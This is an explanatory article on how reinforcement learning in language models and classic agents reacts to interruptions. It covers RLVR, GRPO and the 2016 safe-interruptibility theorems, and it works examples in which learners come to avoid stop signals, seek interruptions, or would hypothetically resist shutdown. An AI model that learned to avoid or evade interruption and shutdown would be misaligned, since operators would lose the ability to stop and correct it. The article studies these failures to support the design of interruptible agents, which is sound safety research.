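# Interruptions in language-model reinforcement learning: whole-answer and token-by-token models

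## Reinforcement learning on language-model answers, and two ways to model it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards behaviour that led to higher rewards. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the answer.

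Such training rarely runs without interruption. A length limit cuts off an answer, a tool the model has called crashes, someone inserts text into a half-written answer, or the training system pauses generation to load newer weights (the numbers that make up the network). AI safety researchers have long asked what a learner picks up from interruptions, especially whether it learns to avoid them. Theorems from 2016 and 2021 give answers, but for agents that act over many steps and learn how much each situation is worth. Whether a language model writing an answer is such an agent depends partly on whether one treats the whole answer as a single choice or each token as a separate choice.

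### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a training program repeatedly draws a question from a dataset and has the model write several answers to it. The answers differ because the model samples each token at random from its own probabilities. A second program, the verifier, checks every answer and returns a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. *ReSyn* (2026) uses this loop and sometimes adds a small reward for the right format.

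Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model can reason however it likes but must put its answer in a marked box. The verifier extracts the number from the box, compares it with 77 and gives a reward of 1 if they match. For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's code against tests, and some set-ups give partial credit based on the share of tests that pass.

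Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that gives the textbook its title, needs a separate neural network to supply the reward, because no program can check whether an explanation is clear or helpful. Developers train that network to imitate human preferences between answers. Lambert worked on the project that coined the name RLVR. The project first planned to use the term "ground truth rewards", but "verifiable rewards" covers more, since a test can accept many different correct programs where no single true answer exists. By November 2026, RLVR was "the standard recipe for teaching language models to reason", according to *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

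### The vocabulary

Most reinforcement learning terms are older than language models and easier to understand without them. Lambert's example is a thermostat that has to learn from scratch to keep a room at 70°F.

- The state is the situation in which the agent chooses: here the room temperature, say 65°F.
- An action is one of the options open to the agent: heater on or heater off.
- The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. "Heater on whenever the room is below 70°F" is a policy that never leaves anything to chance.
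- The state transition is what the environment does after an action: with the heater on, the room warms at a rate that physics decides.
- The reward is a number for each step: +1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target, otherwise 0.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead counts as 0.81.
- The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some step onwards, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1 give a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.
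- The value function V(s) is the average return from a state under a given policy. If half of all runs from 65°F bring a return of 2 and the other half a return of 1, the value of 65°F is 1.5.

When the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process (MDP).

A learner can estimate a value by waiting until the run is over and recording the return. Bootstrapping is quicker because the learner estimates the value of one state from the reward and the estimated value of the next state, as $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Suppose the heater takes the room from 65°F to 67°F with no reward yet, and the current estimate for 67°F is 10. With γ = 0.9, the learner can set the new estimate for 65°F to 9 before the evening ends. Any error in the estimate for 67°F carries over to the estimate for 65°F, and so does any change in what usually happens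 after the room reaches 67°F.

On-policy learning estimates the value of the behaviour that the agent actually follows, and off-policy learning estimates the value of some different behaviour. For example, if a thermostat follows a rule but flips the heater at random one time in ten to explore, an on-policy learner estimates the reward with the random flips included, while an off-policy learner uses the same experience to estimate the reward from following the rule without them. People who train language models use the two terms in a related sense, to describe which version of the model wrote the answers. Lambert calls training on-policy when the current version wrote them, and describes most training runs as slightly off-policy because the weights have changed by the time an answer is used in an update.

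### The policy gradient and GRPO

RLVR normally uses a policy gradient, a method that raises the probability of sampled actions in proportion to how much better than a baseline their reward was. With θ for the weights and J(θ) for the average return, the formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ is the return minus the baseline. The update moves the weights in that direction when $A_t$ is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

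Lambert's derivation begins with the probability of a complete run, which is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each transition. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The starting-state and transition probabilities do not depend on the policy's weights, so their terms have zero gradient and only the policy's terms remain. The learner can therefore improve without a model of its environment.

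Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero. This holds only if the policy being trained also sampled the actions. Otherwise, a leftover term biases the update, as Lambert shows for mismatched training and generation software.

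The methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice in early RLHF, trains a second large network to predict a value at every token. Shao and colleagues did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes G answers to the same question, and the group supplies its own baseline:

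$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model gives four answers to the question about primes and one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the 2024 experiments, this training raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model by roughly four to six percentage points on each of four mathematics benchmarks.

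Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. When only one of sixteen answers is right, the division raises that answer's advantage to about 3.9, so questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves count more than the rest. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division for this reason, but Lambert points out that a rare success on a hard question may be what the model should learn from most.

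GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives the example of a 3,000-token derivation, in which "Let" and "=" receive as much credit as the step that decides the argument. When two answers have the same advantage, tokens in the shorter one still get more weight, because standard GRPO averages over the length of each answer. In an example from Lambert, two answers of four and seven tokens have the same advantage, but each token receives a gradient of 0.25 in the shorter answer and 0.14 in the longer one. Tokens of the question receive no gradient because a loss mask, a setting that excludes chosen tokens, keeps them out of the update.

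### The whole answer as one action

A contextual bandit is a decision problem with a single step. The name comes from the slot machine, the "one-armed bandit": a gambler faces a row of arms, pulls one and collects what it pays. In the contextual version the gambler first sees a clue, the context, and the best arm depends on it. For a language model the prompt x is the context, the whole answer y is the arm, and the verifier pays r(x, y). Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward, which is the goal that *Poly-EPO* (2026) sets for RLVR with a single prompt and a single answer. Written out as a sum, the average is

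$$J(\theta) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \, r(x, y)$$

where p(x) is the probability that training draws the prompt x.

If the model answers the question about primes with only the number, and writes each digit as one token, its answer has three tokens: "7", "7" and the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer. In a contextual bandit, the context is the question, the action is the complete answer "77", the reward is 1, and the episode then ends. An answer of "75" would be a different action, with reward 0. The state does not change within the answer. The answer also does not influence which question comes next, which Chan and colleagues write in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) as P(s′|s, a) = p(s′).

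Treating a whole answer as one step makes the set of possible actions enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different strings of three tokens, and the number grows exponentially with length, as *REBEL* (2024) notes.

### One action per token

The token-level MDP breaks the same answer into steps. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function f, a reward function r and a distribution over starting states. A state is the text so far, including the prompt, and an action is a token from the vocabulary. The transition function is f(s, a) = s|a, where the bar means appending the token to the text, so transitions are deterministic. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) adds a maximum number of steps H, which is the length limit on the model's output.

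For the answer "77" the steps are these:

| Step | State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | "7" | the question, then "7" | 0 |
| 2 | the question, then "7" | "7" | the question, then "77" | 0 |
| 3 | the question, then "77" | end-of-sequence token | none: the episode is over | 1 |

The verifier can score only a finished answer, so the reward arrives at the last step. The discount factor is normally 1, so the return from every step of this answer is also 1. Lambert's reason for leaving out discounting is that the reward scores the whole answer, and nothing justifies giving early tokens less credit than late ones. He thinks discounting may return for models that act as agents, where each tool call or web search is a separate decision with its own consequences.

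The policy here is the model's ordinary next-token distribution. The probability of the bandit's single action is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If the three tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the model produces "77" with probability 0.684.

Papers define the end of an episode differently. Rafailov and colleagues end it at the end-of-sequence token. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), like other recent work on RLVR, ends it at that token or at the length limit, whichever comes first. This second definition makes the limit part of the environment from the start.

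### Where the two descriptions come from

The bandit description of text generation predates today's chatbots. In 2017 two machine-translation groups, Kreutzer and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, trained systems on ratings of complete translations. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) traces RLHF back to this work, which treats a full translated sentence as one action. Papers usually credit the token-level MDP to Ramamurthy and colleagues, who published *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022); *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) still does.

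The 2023 and 2024 papers comparing the two models date from an earlier period, when the reward mostly came from a network trained on human preferences. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) starts with a token-by-token decision process and turns it into a contextual bandit by setting the discount factor to 1 and allowing no further actions after the answer. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues saw the bandit's main appeal as leaving out the dynamics, which the learner has no need to explore because the next state is always the old text plus one token. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues went further, arguing that because the reward comes only at the end of the sequence, it may be more appropriate to treat the whole generation as the action, and that a simple policy gradient with a baseline is then enough.

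Other researchers favoured the token-by-token model. Standard RLHF learned its reward as if for a bandit problem but then ran PPO, with its value estimates, token by token, which Rafailov and colleagues called a contradiction. Zhong and colleagues tried to resolve the mismatch by giving each token its own reward, and their method beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality. This is decent evidence that rewards for single tokens help, but it is less informative about RLVR, where the verifier usually supplies one number per answer.

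Recent papers use both models. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses RLVR as a bandit because the reward belongs to the completed answer. *RePO* (2026) starts from the token-level MDP but trains with GRPO, which assigns an advantage to the whole answer. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) relies on the MDP because, in its theory, a solution is worth more if it comes early within a fixed budget of tokens, and a bandit doesn't represent the order of tokens within an answer. Researchers seem to choose whichever model suits their question, which is reasonable, but common practice therefore doesn't show which model a theorem about interruptions requires.

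### What a learner may pick up from being stopped

If the heater in the thermostat example is noisy, the occupant might switch it off by hand half the time after a long stretch of heating. Long stretches have a return of 10 when the occupant leaves the heater alone and 4 when the occupant switches it off, so they average 7. Short bursts never bother the occupant and have a return of 8. A learner that maximises its average return will settle on short bursts, although long stretches are better when nobody intervenes. It has learned to avoid being stopped without needing any concept of an occupant or a switch.

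The same arithmetic can apply to a language model. If something stops an answer before the result is written, the verifier has nothing to check and gives a reward of 0. If other answers in the group succeed, the stopped answer has a negative advantage, and the update makes its tokens less probable unless a loss mask removes them. When one kind of answer is stopped more often than another, training pushes the model away from that kind, regardless of its quality.

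Policy documents on AI agents use "interruptibility" to mean an operator's power to pause, redirect or halt a running system. But the 2016 and 2021 theorems are about what the agent learns when someone uses that power during training.

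## The 2016 theorems on safely interruptible agents

### The robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which is more important and earns a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. An attempt at outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the trip outside earns nothing, so the robot gets more reward by sorting boxes.

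The robot learns to neglect the more important job, even though the rewards reflect what the owner wants and the person is right to rescue the robot. Orseau and Armstrong attribute this to the robot learning about the rescues as if they were part of its task. They want it to learn as if nobody would ever carry it inside again.

In 2015, Armstrong proposed compensating an agent with extra reward after an interruption. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, explain that this kind of fix is awkward because the designer has to compute the right amount and credit it to the right states. The 2016 approach changes the agent's behaviour instead of its reward.

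### Interruptions as part of the agent

An interruption scheme has three parts, written ⟨I, θ, π^INT⟩.

- The initiation function I takes the agent's history (in an MDP, just the current state s) and returns a number between 0 and 1. It could return 1 when an operator sends a stop signal or the robot nears a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
- The bound θ_t, also between 0 and 1, caps the probability of an interruption at step t. The probability that one starts is θ_t·I(s), with a fresh draw at every step.
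- The interruption policy π^INT chooses the actions during an interruption. It might make the robot step away from the cliff or stop moving.

An operator combines these with the agent's own rule for choosing actions, the base policy π, to give the interrupted policy:

$$\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

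Suppose the robot is in the rain, so I(s) = 1, and θ is 0.9. The interruption policy always chooses "return inside". The base policy chooses "carry a box" with probability 0.8 and "return inside" with probability 0.2. The robot then carries a box with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and returns inside with probability 0.92.

θ and I give the chance that the agent follows the interruption policy once somebody has pressed the stop button. They are therefore properties of the agent, not the environment, and Orseau and Armstrong warn against reading them as the chance that somebody presses the button.

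This affects what the robot learns from. Suppose it chooses "carry a box" in the rain and the person steps in. If the rescue is part of the environment, the robot records that it was outside, carried a box, earned 0 and ended up inside. Half of its attempts to carry a box end like this, so the estimated reward for carrying boxes drops to 0.5. If the rescue is part of the agent, the robot instead records that it was outside, returned inside and earned 0. It records "carry a box" only when it did carry one, so the estimate stays at 1.

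In the theorems, an interruption therefore temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action with another policy's and leaves the environment and the reward unchanged. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to model a pilot who briefly takes over a drone. The pilot's steering command replaces the policy's command, while the flight dynamics and the reward function stay the same.

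Orseau and Armstrong say that this step solves only half of the problem. The robot's estimates also depend on what it expects to do next, and an interruption can change that.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

The definition tests the base policy and not the interrupted one. Imagine that the agent learns under interruptions until time t, and that all interruptions then stop for good. From that point one can compare the base policy with the best possible policy for the environment, π*. Let V_t(π) be the expected discounted reward from following π from time t on, after a history that the interrupted policy produced. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θ_t tending to 1 such that

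$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big[ V_t(\pi^*) - V_t(\pi) \big] = 0$$

In the strong version, this gap itself goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak version only its average over time has to.

The condition that θ tends to 1 prevents a designer from satisfying the definition with θ = 0, which would mean never interrupting the agent. Under this condition, the agent has to end up obeying almost every stop signal while its base policy becomes as good as if there had been none.

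The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was affiliated, presented the work as one part of the larger problem of corrigibility. A corrigible agent helps its operators correct or replace it, whereas a safely interruptible agent only has to be indifferent to interruptions of its everyday behaviour, neither preventing nor provoking them.

The optimal policy π* satisfies the definition trivially, since it is the best policy whatever happened before. A developer could therefore train an agent without interruptions and add the operator afterwards. The definition is harder to satisfy when people interrupt an agent that is still learning.

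### A learner that takes the worse route

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that maximising reward under interruptions can lead an agent away from the best policy. The discount factor is 0.5 and the agent starts in state s₁.

- In s₁, action a earns 1 and takes the agent to s₂. Action b earns 0.9 and keeps it in s₁.
- In s₂, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. Interruptions happen only here, and they force the agent to take b.

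Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Always choosing b is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a is better.

When θ is 0.5, the agent that chooses a still earns 1 at the first step. At the second step it is in s₂, where it earns 1 only if it is not interrupted, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Full reward at every later step would add another 0.5, so the total is at most 1.75. The true value is lower because the agent will face more interruptions later. Choosing b in s₁ is still worth 1.8, since the agent never enters s₂.

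| Choice in s₁ | Value without interruptions | Value with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| always a | 2 | less than 1.75 |
| always b | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will choose b and so avoid every interruption. The value of this policy is 0.2 below what the agent could get if the interruptions stopped. That gap stays the same however long the agent learns, so the policy fails even the weak version of the definition.

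A different schedule for θ would not help. By the same calculation, the value of choosing a is at most 2 − θ/2, which is below 1.8 when θ exceeds 0.4. Every permitted schedule tends to 1, so θ eventually exceeds 0.4.

### Three update rules

The learning rules in the theorems estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there, for every state and action. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the executed action towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and a next action. The learning rate α_t, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

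For Q-learning, the update is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\big]$$

For Sarsa, it is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\big[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

For Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modification, it is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\big[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a')\big], \quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$$

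The only difference is the next action inside the brackets.

| Rule | Next action in the update | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the action with the highest estimate | yes |
| Sarsa | the action the agent actually executes next, including one that an interruption forced | no |
| Safe Sarsa | a fresh sample from the base policy, which the agent need not execute | yes |

In the two-state example, suppose a learner already has the correct values for an uninterrupted agent. In s₂ these are 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for action a and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for action b. The learner takes a in s₁, earns 1 and arrives in s₂, where an interruption forces it to take b. Its target for having chosen a in s₁ is now:

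- Q-learning: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
- Sarsa: 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
- Safe Sarsa: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the base policy would have chosen a in s₂

Without an interruption, the target is 2 under all three rules. With θ = 0.5, Sarsa's target therefore averages 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 from always choosing b. Bootstrapping then uses the lower estimates in later updates, which reduces the value of a further. Under Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, the value of a stays at 2.

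All three rules keep the forced step. When the agent takes b in s₂ and earns 0, the learner updates its estimate for b in s₂. This update is correct because b does earn 0 there. An interruption does harm only when it lowers the estimate for the action before it.

The proofs compare the values at which each rule settles. Sarsa's final values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\theta I(s')\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi^{\mathrm{INT}}} Q(s',a') + \big(1-\theta I(s')\big)\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

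With θ = 0, only the maximum remains, and this becomes the equation for Q-learning. In both cases the average update is a contraction: it shrinks the largest error in the estimates by at least the factor γ, apart from a disturbance that dies out as the agent explores less. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single set of values. For Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, these values do not depend on θ, and the base policies become optimal. Sarsa's values change with θ, and in the two-state example its base policy chooses b.

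Orseau and Armstrong attributed the difference to whether learning is off-policy or on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this distinction does not determine it.

### A condition on each single update

The 2016 definition is about the limit of learning, so it is of little use where learning may never settle. This happens when several agents learn at once, because each of them keeps changing the situation for the others. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed a condition that one can check at every update. For a single agent it reads

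$$P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t, \theta) = P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t)$$

The distribution of the new estimates must not depend on θ, given the current estimates, the state and the executed action. Interruptions may change how often the agent gets into a situation, but not what it learns there. El Mhamdi and colleagues also require that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that θ tends to 1.

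In the example above, Q-learning's target for action a in s₁ is 2 whatever θ is, so Q-learning meets the condition. Sarsa's target is 1.5 with probability θ and 2 otherwise, so Sarsa fails it. Safe Sarsa meets the condition because it samples the next action from the base policy.

The condition does not guarantee an optimal policy. Interruptions can still cause the agent to update some estimates more often than others, and if learning could converge to more than one result, this may make one of them more likely.

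The effect of an interruption also depends on whose action it replaces. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car loses time whenever Adam brakes, so it learns to follow too closely. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, so for its learner Adam's braking is part of the environment.

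The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if the choices match. The first agent sees only its own choice. The second currently prefers 1, explores at random with probability ε, and must play 1 when interrupted, which happens with probability θ. If the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward with probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε = 0.1, that is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.025 with θ = 0.5. Q-learning cannot correct for this, because the interruptions change the reward that follows the first agent's action.

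### What the theorems assume

The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa rest on a long list of assumptions.

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions. It is also communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time.
- Rewards stay within fixed limits, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The learner keeps a table with a separate value for each pair of state and action.
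- For each entry in the table, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not. A rate of 1/n at the n-th update meets this condition.
- The agent takes every action in every state infinitely often, even under interruptions, while its base policy comes to choose the action with the highest value.
- θ stays below 1 at every step and tends to 1.
- The initiation function and the interruption policy depend only on the current state. Orseau and Armstrong add this to simplify the proofs and say that most of the results do not need it.
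- The reward function is correct for the task. The theorems are about interruptions that distort the learning of a good goal, and they do not repair a bad one.

The two-state example shows why θ must stay below 1. If the agent were interrupted on every visit to s₂, it would never take action a there, and its estimate for that action would stay at its initial value.

Orseau and Armstrong give schedules that are slow enough. If n is the number of visits to a state, the agent can explore there with probability c/√n and use θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With m possible actions, each has a probability of at least cc′/(mn) on each visit. The sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, which guarantees that the agent tries each action infinitely often. With c′ = 1, θ reaches 0.9 after 100 visits to a state and 0.99 after 10,000. A smaller c′ makes the agent obey sooner but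 lowers the minimum probability of each action. Another option is θ = 1 − c′/log t, which with c′ = 1 is still only about 0.93 after a million steps. The agent would then ignore about one stop signal in fourteen, which an operator who needs it to stop immediately would find hard to accept.

Riedl and Harrison object that designers have to find the schedule by experiment. This is only partly fair, since the theorems supply explicit schedules. But those schedules guarantee good behaviour only in the limit, and a designer with a limited number of steps would still have to tune them. Riedl and Harrison propose instead moving the agent into a simulation when someone presses the button. While a person controls the physical robot, the agent goes on acting and earning reward in the simulation, so it never experiences a loss. This avoids the schedule but needs a simulation in which actions have the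 same results as in the real world.

The assumption of a table is a more serious restriction for modern systems. A neural network shares its weights between states, so an update in one state changes the estimates in others. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work and warned that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into.

Interruptions cause a different problem for agents with memory. Conrad and colleagues trained drone policies that keep a running summary of past observations. During an override, the summary filled with the results of manoeuvres the policy had not chosen, and the drones collided more often after regaining control. The best of three redesigned networks cut these collisions by 74%. The 2016 theorems concern what an agent learns in the long run, so they don't cover the moments after it regains control.

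Orseau and Armstrong prove one theorem without the finite table, for an ideal agent that no computer could run. This agent has a list of all computable deterministic environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, and sometimes explores at random. With θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), it is weakly safely interruptible. Interruptions change which actions the agent takes, but it still observes the environment's true response to each action, so it can still rule out wrong candidates. Orseau and Armstrong present this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down because it expects to lose reward. The theorem shows that such resistance is not inevitable, but it gives much less reason for confidence about agents that people actually train.

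The theorems don't cover interruptions that the agent can see coming, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. In that case the agent should prepare so that the shutdown disrupts its work as little as possible. "Safely Interruptible Agents" says this may need a completely different solution.

### Deleting interrupted episodes

A simpler idea is to delete every episode that contains an interruption and learn from the rest. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that this is also likely to introduce a bias, and they point to an example worked through in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*.

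An agent in state s₀ chooses between actions a and b. Action b leads to an average reward of 1/2 one step later. Action a leads to a state from which the agent moves randomly to either s₃ or s₄, with an average reward of 1/3. With γ = 0.9, b is worth 0.45 and a is worth 0.30, so b is better.

Now an interruption occurs whenever the agent enters s₃, and the designer deletes the whole episode. In the remaining episodes, action a always leads to s₄, where the average reward is 2/3. The estimated value of a doubles to 0.60, so the agent switches to a, which is the worse action and leads to s₃ more often. Deletion has made the agent seek interruptions, whereas Sarsa would have learned to avoid them. The bias remains if the interruption probability in s₃ is constant and slightly below 1.

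El Mhamdi and colleagues do remove data in one of their methods, and they prove that it is sound. When agents receive a signal that an interruption has happened, they can drop the interrupted steps and learn from the others. The proof needs the interruption to be independent of what the environment did in response to the action:

$$P(\text{interrupted} \mid s, a, r, s') = P(\text{interrupted} \mid s, a)$$

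In the example with s₃, whether an episode is kept depends on the state the agent happened to reach after its action. Deletion therefore removes the bad outcomes of action a and keeps the good ones.

### The open question about policy search

Q-learning and Sarsa learn values and derive a policy from them, whereas policy-search methods adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong wrote in their conclusion that it was unclear whether policy-search methods, such as Williams's 1992 work on policy gradients, could easily be made safely interruptible. This open question matters more for language models than any of the proven results, because RLVR relies on policy gradients.

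*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), which Orseau co-wrote, says that on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa and policy gradient are not safely interruptible, but that a simple modification can sometimes fix this. It cites the 2016 theorems in support, which include such a modification only for Sarsa.

Langlois and Everitt gave a partial answer in 2021 by proving that if a method finds the policy with the highest average reward under interruptions, that policy takes the interruptions into account. Their result covers evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and other methods that use only the total reward of each policy. In the two-state example, these methods would all choose b.

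A possible solution for policy gradients is to leave forced actions out of the update. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that differentiating the interrupted policy does this automatically. Let g(s) be the probability of an interruption in state s. The interruption policy does not depend on the weights being trained, so its gradient is zero. If g(s) is always 0 or 1, interrupted steps contribute no gradient and the other steps keep their usual gradient.

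Leaving the forced step out of the update does not make the method safely interruptible. In the two-state example, the agent itself chose a in s₁, so that step stays in the update, and its return still includes the 0 that follows when an interruption forces b in s₂. With θ = 0.5, always choosing a is worth less than 1.75, and the gradient pushes the policy towards b just as it would if the forced step were included.

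*Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation (2018)* uses the same effect on purpose. A human expert takes over a robot before it collides with something, and each takeover adds a penalty. The policy-gradient part of the update skips the steps when the expert is in control, and a separate imitation term trains the robot to act as the expert would on those steps. The penalty still counts against the robot's earlier choices, so it learns to avoid situations in which the expert would step in. If the takeover were a stop button, this avoidance would be the failure that Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent.

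A possible repair is to replace the observed return with values learned by a rule such as Safe Sarsa, so that a forced action no longer lowers the credit for the choice before it. The value estimates in Ma and colleagues' method would not work for this because, like Sarsa's, they converge to the values of the interrupted policy. GRPO has no value estimates to replace. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proof that any policy-gradient method is safely interruptible in the 2016 sense.

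## When the executed action differs from the chosen one: the off-switch and whisky experiments

The 2016 theorems cover one kind of override, in which a second policy sometimes chooses the agent's action. The executed action can also differ from the chosen one for other reasons. A worn motor may execute "left" as "straight on", a safety filter may replace a dangerous command with a milder one, and a policy compressed to fit a small chip may choose differently from the original. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt modeled all of these together and worked out which learning algorithms adapt to them and which ignore them.

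### The modified-action MDP

The model is a Markov decision process with one extra part. States, actions, transitions, rewards and the discount factor stay as they were, and the modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The environment's response and the reward both depend on the executed action. In an ordinary MDP, this probability is π(a|s). Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. For interruptions, these are the base policy and the interrupted policy.

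P_A can be the 2016 formula for the interrupted policy or a ban on certain actions. Suppose a policy gives "left" a probability of 0.5, "right" 0.3 and "wait" 0.2, and a rule forbids "left". P_A sets the probability of "left" to 0 and scales up the others in proportion, so the agent executes "right" with probability 0.6 and "wait" with 0.4.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, including what it would do in other states and how it computes its choices. For example, a supervisor might inspect the activations of the agent's neural network and let the agent proceed only if they look acceptable.

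### Four objectives

The standard definitions of the best policy all agree in an ordinary MDP, but they no longer do once the executed action can differ from the chosen one. Langlois and Everitt analyse four objectives.

- **Reward maximisation** looks for the policy with the highest average return while the modifications are in force. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms work this way: they try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most.
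- **Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning, which values the next state by its best action. P_A plays no part in this, so the solution is the best policy for a world without modifications.
- **Virtual policy value** is the objective behind Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa. It draws the next action from the agent's own policy, so P_A is absent here too, and the solution is the same as for Bellman optimality.
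- **Empirical policy value** is the objective behind ordinary Sarsa, here called Empirical Sarsa, which uses the action that the agent really executes next. The values are then the true returns of the modified policy. But the agent still picks the action with the highest value as if it were certain to execute it, so it allows for modifications at later steps and ignores them at the current one.

Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not by itself determine what behaviour it learns when the executed action differs from the chosen one. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it evaluates the agent's current policy, yet it ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning, which is off-policy.

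Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, with a table of values, converge to the best policy for the unmodified world if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. This extends the 2016 result for Q-learning from interruptions to any P_A. Choosing at random one time in ten doesn't guarantee that the agent meets this condition, because P_A may block the same action every time.

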